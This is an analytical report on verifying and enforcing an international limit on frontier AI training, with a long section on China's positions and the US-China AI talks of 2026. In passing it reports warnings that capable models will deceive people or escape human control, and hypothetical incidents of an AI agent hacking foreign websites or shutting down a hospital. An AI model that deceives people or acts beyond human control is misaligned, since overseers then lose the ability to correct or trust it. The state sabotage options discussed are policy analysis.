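Baker and colleagues arrange the available methods into six layers:

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of what it ran | Simple versions are common, but versions a rival could trust need development | States may distrust the supplier, and old chips may need replacing |
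| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job | Needs development, though engineers could add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors estimate total computing, and trusted computers re-run samples | Needs development | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted clusters |
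| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Ready | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Ready | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use | Uncertain results that are hard to prove to other countries |

Baker and colleagues think any one layer could verify compliance if states implemented it fully, and that several together would make up for each other's weaknesses. But they concede that states could probably get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in under two years. A year later, Scher and colleagues expected on-chip controls to need another two to five years of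 work before they could resist a capable state that tried to break them in secret.

An agreement could start without this equipment, but it would place a greater burden on data centre owners. Inspectors could work permanently at the data centres, as two federal inspectors do at each American commercial nuclear plant. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, the MIRI draft would require the owner to shut it down.

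Satellites can photograph a data centre's cooling equipment and power lines and measure its heat, but they can't show what it is computing. Baker and colleagues count satellite images as a supplement to the six layers because the images are less robust. Scher and Thiergart expect that even with meters inside the building, inspectors would find it difficult to tell training from other work by power use if a state were trying to mislead them.

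People may be easier to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. The paper that introduced DeepSeek-V3 lists 199 contributors. If 50 of them stopped publishing and moved to an obscure town, foreign intelligence agencies would want to know why. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

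The MIRI draft would let inspectors interview such researchers and track where they work. It would also protect whistleblowers, cancel any contract that forbids them to speak and offer their families asylum. An engineer on a secret project might take up the offer because he thinks the project could kill him too. But the Chinese and Russian governments treat unauthorised contact with foreigners about state secrets as a serious crime, so he would be taking a great risk.

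### What would stay hidden, and for how long

Small clusters, research by a handful of people, work inside military or intelligence facilities and some uses of existing models would remain hard to detect. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for forbidden research. They were not very worried about this, because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to advance such research much. Models have improved since, and an agreement signed now would have to allow for that.

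No state is known to have tried to hide a large AI project from inspectors, so estimates of how long one could stay hidden rest on analogies. The Soviet Union kept proof of its biological weapons programme from the West for 17 years after signing the ban on such weapons. Iraq hid most of its biological programme from United Nations inspectors for about four years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. In both cases, a defector mattered more to detection than any instrument. Unlike those programmes, however, a large AI project needs tens of megawatts of electricity and chips that only a few factories in the world can make, which may make it harder to hide.

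An AI project might also need to stay hidden for much less time. Suppose a state takes six months to build a secret data centre and four months to train a model in it. If others have a 5 percent chance of discovering the project each month, it has a 60 percent chance of finishing unnoticed. At 20 percent a month, that falls to 11 percent. Matching the worked example's 86 percent chance of detection would require a monthly chance of about 18 percent. If the state already had a hidden data centre, only the four months of training would remain, and the monthly chance would have to be about 39 percent. The first count of existing chips may therefore matter more than any later inspection.

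### When inspectors look like spies

More inspection would raise the chance of detection, but governments have often refused it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model in which one state might arm in secret and its rival might respond by arming too, or by attacking. A deal could spare both states an arms buildup or a war. It has to make cheating visible enough to deter (the transparency requirement) without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal (the security requirement).

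The transparency requirement sets a minimum for the chance that monitoring detects an attempt to arm in a given period, and the security requirement sets a maximum. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Suppose the United States would accept no less than a 70% chance of detection, but inspections that achieved more than 50% would show it how to cripple China's forces. The two countries could not reach a deal, although both would gain from one.

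The minimum inspection needed to detect cheating rises when a state could arm quickly, when doing so would greatly shift the balance of power, or when the weapon resembles civilian goods. Frontier AI appears to meet all three conditions. The maximum inspection a state will accept falls when the state is generally closed, or when inspectors would need access to sites that also hold other secrets. This maximum appears to be low for China and Russia.

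Coe and Vaynman find in three sets of cases that states resisted inspections that could reveal more than whether they were complying. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because Saddam thought the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections that would have shown how weak its forces were. States did agree to naval limits, because spies could count battleships without inspections. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could monitor on their own, and accepted inspectors only in the rare cases where inspections would reveal little else.

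Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would leave a suspicious state no worse off than if it had never signed, whether or not the other side was revisionist. For this to hold in an AI agreement, a compliant state would also have to be able to restart as quickly as a cheater, which it could not do if it had broken up its research teams during the pause while the cheater had kept its own together.

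AI inspections might reveal less than inspections of missile bases, since private companies own most frontier data centres and run them for customers. Power meters and slow cables reveal nothing about a model's design, and a secure cluster could check code samples without letting inspectors keep any. If these methods worked, they would raise *t* without revealing much else.

The methods that exist today are far more intrusive, and they are mostly the ones a closed state would like least. A foreign inspector who reads training code sees what a rival company would like to steal. At chip clusters run by military and intelligence agencies, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors less physical access and rely more on automated checks, though they admit that other parties may find this unfair. A whistleblower programme that offers Chinese engineers asylum abroad would look to Beijing very much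 like a way to recruit spies.

The MIRI draft would require each government to register the location of all its large clusters and concentrate them in fewer places, partly because that makes them easier to disable if the government cheats. China would be giving the United States a list of targets under an agreement that allows attacks on them in some circumstances. If Coe and Vaynman's model is right, this would make China want less inspection, so stronger enforcement could weaken detection.

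*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines a related dilemma in which states want to curb military competition over a technology without losing its civilian uses. AI chips serve both purposes, so inspectors can't just look for military ones. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that leadership changes or social unrest can still open the way to arms control, and that states that expected deception then sometimes risk an agreement with intensive verification. Such an opening would be hard to predict in either China or Russia.

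### Punishing a violation

The MIRI draft has the most detailed plan for what should happen after a suspicion arises. It escalates roughly as follows:

1. A government reports its concern to the suspected state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain.
2. The Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.
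3. If the council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions.
4. Governments can restrict trade, freeze assets, deny visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. As a last resort, they can sabotage AI projects by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb data centres.

Because the council decides by consensus, China and the United States could each veto an inspection of a site on their own territory. The drafters modelled these inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Even so, the convention's members went more than 25 years without requesting one. A veto would at least look suspicious, and Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as itself a violation. But the case of Iraq is a reason for caution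 in inferring from a refusal that a country is hiding something.

The draft partly gets around the veto by letting any party with credible evidence take the last two steps alone, with the council reviewing that party's actions afterward. This makes punishment possible but leaves each government to judge its rivals. An appeal to the Security Council would achieve little against China or Russia, because both have a veto there too.

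Sanctions can work. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 after years of sanctions, most of which were lifted in return. But sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and Russia has gone on fighting in Ukraine under some of the heaviest sanctions any large economy has faced. Sanctions on China would badly hurt the countries imposing them, since so many of their factories depend on Chinese parts. Sanctions also take years to work, whereas a breakout might take months. In the worked example, a larger penalty makes cheating less attractive, but only if governments would actually impose it.

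Sceptics of arms control doubt that Washington would penalise a violation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the American government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty gives this some support, since the United States left about five years after it publicly accused Russia of a violation. But governments may also wait because they are unsure that a violation occurred, or because they do not want to reveal a source inside the other side's programme. An AI agreement would give them much less time to wait.

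### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of enforcement that needs no treaty, called mutual assured AI malfunction after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival getting close to AI dominance would sabotage the rival's project. It could start with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Since every government would expect the same treatment, none would make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already more or less in this position. The threat of sabotage could also deter a state that refused to join an agreement.

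The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one important respect. Everybody would notice a nuclear attack, but a state would have to sabotage an AI project based on a guess about what a model inside a rival's building might soon be able to do. It may attack a harmless project if it acts early, but it may be too late if it waits for certainty. A government that knew its rivals thought this way might also mistake an ordinary breakdown in its own data centre for an attack.

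The other main objection is the risk of escalation. Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for using force or sabotage to stop a weapons programme: the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Unlike Iraq and Iran, China and Russia have nuclear weapons, and either might see an attack on its data centres as the start of a wider attack. In the MIRI draft, parties promise not to treat measured action of this kind as a provocation, but a state that has already broken the agreement is unlikely to keep that promise.

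Attacks on nuclear powers don't always lead to nuclear war. India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, bombed each other's territory in May 2025 and stopped after four days. The next month Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian strategic bombers at their bases, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. These cases suggest that a limited strike could stay limited, but they are poor evidence that it would if the target believed it was about to lose the most important technology of the century.

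Covert sabotage is a more credible threat than open attack because the victim can choose to ignore the damage. But sabotage mostly delays a program. Iran replaced its broken centrifuges and went on enriching uranium, and a state can keep copies of a finished model in many places. A government would probably risk open attack only if it thought a rival's success meant defeat or extinction. The deterrent is therefore strongest when leaders on both sides already fear the technology, which is also when they have the most reason to sign a treaty.

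### Leaving within the rules

A state can avoid most of these dangers by leaving openly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys how earlier treaties ended or let their members go. The main arms control cases and the Paris climate agreement look like this:

| Treaty | Duration | Notice required | Who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | To the end of 1936 at least | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone |
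| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, then extended without limit | 3 months | North Korea in 2003, though many states don't accept its exit |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
| START I | 15 years | 6 months | Nobody |
| New START | 10 years, extended by 5 | 3 months | Nobody, but Russia suspended its participation |
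| Paris Agreement | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 years | The United States, twice |

(Finke gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, but the treaty's text requires three.)

None of the surveyed treaties specifies when its purpose has been achieved and the limits can end. The nuclear and biological treaties use the same "extraordinary events" formula for withdrawal as the MIRI draft, and the withdrawing state decides whether it applies. Neither China nor Russia has left any treaty in the table. Outside the table, Russia left the Open Skies Treaty in 2021, a year after the United States, and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2023. Remaining in a treaty doesn't prove compliance, since the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention while still a party to it.

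Finke proposes a five-year agreement on training. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social disruption. If the parties had not agreed on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A party could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

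The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts to build a data centre for them. Members need to be released from the agreement before that country catches up. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre allows 12 months, but one developer completed a frontier facility in about four, so Finke chose four. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, only 28 percent had notice periods of four months or less. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

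This reasoning assumes a limit so high that a country needs a huge data centre to reach it. Under the MIRI draft, about 1,000 chips would reach the ceiling in twelve days, and a country could install that many in much less than four months. The clause would also let a member planning to break out prepare openly for four months and start a very large run the next day. The MIRI draft's twelve months' notice and surrender of large clusters are safer for the states that remain, but they give governments a reason not to sign. Its drafters also mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres, though few generals would want a rival to have one.

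The five-year term has a similar weakness. Finke notes that developers who expected the agreement to lapse would use its last months to prepare for a race. Governments would expect this of each other, and each would have a reason to start early. Extending the agreement well before it expires would help, but would also give the new organisation less time to find good conditions.

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, and that no party can switch off another's chips. The great powers would then face "only minor material factors", and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, to show that the design could survive without better enforcement. But concern for reputation did not lead China to accept the South China Sea ruling or Russia to respect Ukraine's borders. Reputational pressure works best when a state needs future deals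 with the countries it would offend, and Finke admits that a state with advanced AI might need them less. A government that expected AI to be decisive would therefore have the least reason to protect its reputation.

### What a holdout could do

A membership of NATO and China would leave out Russia, India and the Gulf states. Taken literally, it would also leave out Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and the members could not control the chip supply without them. Finke expects the signatories to press the others to join, and the MIRI draft's near-ban on selling chips to non-members would add to the pressure.

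A holdout would keep the chips it already owned. These usually last only a few years, so the ban on sales would hurt more over time unless the holdout could smuggle replacements or make its own. The MIRI draft would still let it rent chips in member countries, though inspectors would monitor their use and members could end the arrangement. The holdout could also do the research that members had forbidden and publish the results. A method that halved the computing needed for a given model would also help any secret projects in member countries.

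Members would have a weak legal case for using force to stop a non-member's training run, because a treaty doesn't bind states that never signed it. The MIRI drafters rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter mentions that right in connection with an armed attack, and many lawyers would doubt that a training run is one. If the holdout had nuclear weapons, as Russia does, the risk of retaliation would be a larger obstacle than the law.

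A holdout might be able to bring down the agreement without building a frontier model. Finke thinks that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members could count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which can justify leaving even a treaty with no exit clause. A government that wanted to end the limits could therefore buy chips, announce a large data centre and wait for worried members to give notice of withdrawal. If it wanted a say in the limits instead, it could make the same preparations and then offer to stop in exchange for a seat on the council.

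## China's interests and stated position on limits to AI

Any agreement on frontier training would need to include China, because a halt by the United States alone would let Chinese developers catch up. Chinese officials have called for international rules on AI since 2023, and some have warned that humans could lose control of AI. They have not publicly offered to cap the size of a training run.

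### What Chinese officials have said

In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that the world had to keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse", and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". That October the foreign ministry published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which backed UN talks on an international institution for AI. The next month China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety from a summit in Britain. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects these and other statements as evidence that Beijing wants to cooperate. They are too general to settle the question, since a government could support all of them and still train the largest models it can.

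A July 2024 report by the Communist Party's Central Committee is better evidence, because Chinese officials have to act on such documents. It listed AI risks next to biohazards and natural disasters and called for monitoring AI safety. The Economist, which MIRI quotes, interpreted this as Xi Jinping's clearest signal yet that he took fears of catastrophe seriously.

In 2025 Chinese officials often combined warnings about safety with complaints about American policy. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos that reckless competition could produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. In February US Vice President JD Vance accused authoritarian regimes of using AI for spying and propaganda. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China opposed "drawing ideological lines", according to The Nation's *China urges against drawing ‘ideological lines’ in AI development*.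 In September Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council that AI must stay under human control and that countries should act together against its misuse by terrorists and criminals. He also urged them to oppose "unilateralism and protectionism", as CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons* reports.

Beijing made its most detailed proposals in July 2025, at a conference in Shanghai where Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework "as soon as possible". The Global AI Governance Action Plan, published that day, proposed risk testing and "a widely recognized safety governance framework", but most of it was about spreading AI through open-source models, help for developing countries and faster construction of data centres. China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and offered to host it in Shanghai. This makes China look reformist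 in the four-type scheme described earlier, since it is trying to shape the rules by founding and hosting the main institution.

In 2025, China also set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It is a network of research bodies with no power to regulate companies. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, has warned of "existential risks" and said that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Another, Zeng Yi, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Their views probably reach senior officials, but neither man speaks for the government.

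In September 2026, Beijing responded more directly to talk of a slowdown after Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for one. Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, and that all parties should work together. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Amodei had also asked Washington to keep the best chips and chip-making equipment from China and had warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Guo was therefore answering a question about an essay that proposed both a global slowdown and continued American superiority. We can learn very little from his answer about how Beijing would receive a limit that applied equally to both countries, although some headlines made the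 response sound like a refusal to slow down.

### The talks of 2026

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI risk then stopped until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The presidents met again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After each meeting the two sides described the results somewhat differently:

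| Meeting in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on "AI protocols" to keep powerful models from non-state groups | A "constructive exchange" and a future dialogue between governments, with no topics named |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | A communication mechanism for AI incidents, and a dialogue in November |
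| Shenzhen, November | Humans must take part in military decisions that use AI | The two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

Progress after the May meeting was slow. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said talks could start within four to eight weeks, but in late July China's foreign ministry still said only that China was willing to implement the leaders' consensus, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations in September.

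The September channel is the most practical result so far, although the governments did not say which incidents they would report. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each notification would contain. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country would likely trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo added that the governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

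The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, still used "artificial intelligence" in November. The difference in wording is trivial, but it suggests that American claims about what China has accepted should be treated with some caution.

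More importantly, the Shenzhen accounts differ over military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he also described a narrower rule covering only "major" military actions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control but does not mention military decisions. China may well accept Bessent's version, which goes a little further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it has not endorsed it.

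Even if both sides accept the rule, it may change little. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the rule would work. An officer who approves every target a machine suggests is involved in the decision, though he may have only a few seconds to consider each one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions belong to humans.

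None of these understandings limits training, so China could comply with all of them while a Chinese company trained a model a hundred times larger than any it has now. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would help governments judge which models are dangerous, but would not stop anyone from building them. The two governments have not even agreed to notify each other before large training runs, an early step in the path the MIRI drafters outline.

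### Why Beijing might accept a limit

The Communist Party has an unusually strong interest in keeping control of powerful technology. It spent decades making sure that no army, company or church in China could challenge it, and an AI system that escaped human control would be a new kind of threat. The Party has this interest whether or not it trusts the United States. But as the stag hunt example showed, this gives China a reason to stop only if stopping makes disaster less likely.

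AI that stays under human control can also threaten the Party's political control. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to make public chatbots reflect "core socialist values", and many of them must pass a security assessment before launch. More capable models are harder to supervise, especially once developers publish them for anyone to modify. Beijing can address much of this threat by restricting what the public may use, so it supports limits on deployment more strongly than limits on training.

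Chinese officials and scholars also worry that small groups could use AI to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes that neither China nor the United States would benefit if individuals gained capabilities that once required a state laboratory. She also fears that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The two countries have a common interest here, much as the superpowers did in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. But they can agree to keep powerful models from terrorists while continuing to build such models themselves.

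Anthropic's Mythos model seems to have made the danger more concrete to Chinese officials. In DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that officials first suspected American hype or a pretext for denying China access. They then began to worry that American companies could develop powerful tools for cyberattacks, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics networks exposed. Lee thinks this gives China a real incentive to support rules on misuse and crisis communication. The same worry also gives China a reason to build a comparable model.

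Finally, an agreement could stop a race that China is losing. Japan accepted an inferior naval ratio in 1922 for much the same reason, but a common limit on training would give China better terms than Japan got, since it would hold both countries to the same rule. This argument holds only if Chinese leaders expect to stay behind. If they expect to overtake the United States in five years, a limit signed now would prevent them from doing so.

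### Why it might refuse

Many American observers think Beijing expects to catch up. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, argues that China is close enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Similarly, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the trailing state was harder to persuade to pause than the leading one.

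Economic growth gives China another reason to refuse a limit on training. Its workforce is shrinking, and the government wants AI used throughout the economy. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for adoption of smart devices and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Lee writes that Beijing sees agents as a chance to leap ahead and will probably write rules for them while speeding up their use. But a limit on training would hurt growth less than this suggests, because factories and hospitals could keep using existing models, which most of them have hardly begun to exploit.

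The armed forces would object too. Liao says the People's Liberation Army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. But much of this work depends on small, specialised models that would fall below the limits in the MIRI draft. The limits would constrain the military more if general-purpose AI turned out to be decisive in war.

China's most frequent complaint is that Washington uses safety to protect its lead. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless, said many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly, KPBS reports. The suspicion is self-serving, but it has a reasonable basis, because several prominent Americans who want to slow AI development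 also want to stay ahead of China.

### How far behind China is

According to CBS News, Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people put the lead at two years. He was explaining why he did not want to share technology, and he gave no source. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with gaps of four to fourteen months. The MIRI drafters estimate that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind. KPBS reports that by some measures Chinese models are already as capable as American ones, and that they are often cheaper to use.

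These estimates partly measure different things. Public tests compare released models, and American companies have sometimes held back their strongest ones, so the tests may understate the gap. If Chinese developers get much of their performance from distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones, their models may be only months behind even though the developers would be much further behind working alone. In that case, an American halt would slow them down as well.

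The gap in chips appears to be wider. Bessent said Chinese chip makers are "probably many years behind". He too had an interest in saying so, since he was defending American export controls. But Chinese AI companies' continuing demand for foreign chips also points to a serious gap.

China's lag of about a year makes an agreement harder to negotiate because it lets American leaders think they can win and Chinese leaders think they can catch up. China would be more willing to accept a common limit if it were much further behind, and the United States would be more willing if it had no lead.

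### Chips and bargaining power

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It has since partly relaxed the restrictions. Nvidia's H200 is now the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence, but they have ordered few. Bessent attributes this to China's effort to build its own chip industry. Lee describes a dispute inside the Chinese system, in which AI companies want the computing power and security officials fear dependence on American technology. Beijing has delayed purchases while the two sides argue.

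Until recently, Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries. The US Commerce Department introduced a rule to stop companies from avoiding the restrictions this way, according to its export-control agency, BIS (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The licence requirement also applies when a data centre trains models for Chinese companies, and existing providers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

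The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At the speeds assumed in the MIRI draft, that many chips would reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 days but would take more than four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule therefore leaves Chinese companies room for smaller projects abroad but makes frontier training there very difficult without American permission. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media posts for users.

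This rule weakens China in an open race, which should make a common limit more attractive to China. Washington could also offer to lift restrictions in return for Chinese compliance. The rule also requires chip suppliers to find out who uses foreign data centres, which is part of the tracking that an agreement would need.

In Beijing's view, however, the United States has limited China's computing power but not that of American companies. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask why they should commit to a treaty in return for chips when Washington can change its export rules three days before a summit. They also have some leverage. China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025, American industry still depends on them,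 and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

American leverage will probably shrink over time. The harder it is for Chinese companies to get foreign chips, the more reason Beijing has to fund domestic ones, even if they are inferior at first. Inspectors could count chips made by TSMC with help from Taiwan and its partners, but they would need Beijing's permission to count chips at a Chinese factory. An agreement signed while China still depends heavily on foreign chips would therefore be easier to verify than one signed in ten years.

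### Could Beijing make its companies comply?

The Chinese government can treat its own companies harshly. In 2020 it stopped the financial company Ant Group's stock market launch, which would have been the world's largest, days before it was due. The next year it ordered app stores to remove Didi, the country's main ride-hailing service. Only a handful of Chinese companies train models near the frontier, so officials would have far fewer firms to watch than they did when small foam factories were using CFC-11.

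The H200 dispute is more direct evidence that Beijing can restrain its AI companies. Leading Chinese AI companies wanted the chips and Washington was willing to license them, but Beijing held up the purchases. If it can keep companies from buying computing power they want, it could probably keep them from starting a large training run. Its motive in this case was national self-reliance, though, and officials might enforce an international agreement less enthusiastically. Provincial governments that had invested in a local AI company might also protect it from enforcement.

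A common objection is that Chinese regulators lack independence. The objection holds for cheating by the state but is much weaker for cheating by companies. The Cyberspace Administration, which oversees public chatbots, is also an office of the Communist Party. If Party leaders ordered a secret training run, the agency could not refuse to cooperate, a Chinese court would not stop them, and a newspaper that reported it would be in serious trouble. But the agency could still enforce a rule on companies very strictly if its leaders wanted it enforced.

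An agreement therefore could not rely on Chinese regulators' reports alone. But because of its control over Chinese companies, Beijing could not plausibly claim ignorance if inspectors found 50,000 undeclared chips at a large one.

### Hopeful, sceptical and Chinese readings

In a memo on China's public statements, MIRI concludes that Beijing has been open to working with other countries on AI rules since 2017 or earlier. The memo shows that the idea of losing control of AI is respectable in China, including among people close to the government, which is evidence against the claim that Chinese leaders regard the danger as an American invention. But MIRI collected only encouraging statements, and it campaigns for the agreement that those statements are supposed to make plausible. The 2017 date comes from China's national AI development plan, which set the goal of making the country the world's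 main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Beijing has pursued both safety and leadership for almost a decade, and the memo says little about which it would choose if it couldn't have both.

Sceptics start from what the governments have agreed so far, and McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Other sceptics suspect that China talks about safety to slow its rivals down or to get chip controls lifted. China's statements about safety are compatible with that suspicion, because Beijing gave up nothing by making them. But if Beijing wanted only to slow its rivals, it should have welcomed the American calls for pacing in September, and it attacked the most prominent one. Its reaction looks more like that of a government that expects any American plan to be unfair.

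Chinese experts mostly want cooperation far narrower than a limit on training. AI Safety in China gathered their views from around the time of the May summit. Xiao calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises and ways to report incidents. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia. Elsewhere he writes that weak trust and the difficulty of verification hinder deeper nuclear agreements, as Xiao and colleagues show.

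Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is the most specific about terms. She wants both sides to share incident reports and testing methods, but says China would not accept a passive role in compliance rules "defined unilaterally by the US". She also opposes using AI security as a general excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or the movement of scientists. The MIRI draft restricts or monitors all three. Cai also wants developing countries to have a say and rejects a closed club of technological powers. This is hard to reconcile with a two-member council, even one that includes China.

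The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential Beijing think tank, argues that only China and the United States have the resources and influence to move the world towards effective rules. China might therefore accept a leading role more readily if the council also had seats for other countries. It has a similar role at the UN, where it holds a veto and still presents itself as a voice of the developing world.

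These experts published in a country where open disagreement with official policy is risky. None of them endorses a cap on training, which suggests that Beijing has not begun to prepare the public for one. However, Chinese scholars had little reason to propose a cap that Washington rejects.

### Terms that could change the answer

A freeze at each country's current level would be the hardest limit for China to accept, because it would keep the United States permanently ahead. China has refused the nuclear equivalent for that reason. An equal ceiling below the level both countries have already reached would be much easier to accept, because neither could lawfully train anything larger.

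Even an equal ceiling would leave the two countries unequal if the agreement collapsed. Suppose the United States had 100,000 H100-class chips available for a breakout and China had 10,000. American developers could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days, while Chinese developers would need 117. China would probably ask for measures to narrow this gap, such as slow connections between chips in both countries' data centres or a limit on the total number of chips. The United States would find slow connections easier to accept, because American companies could keep their chips and go on serving customers.

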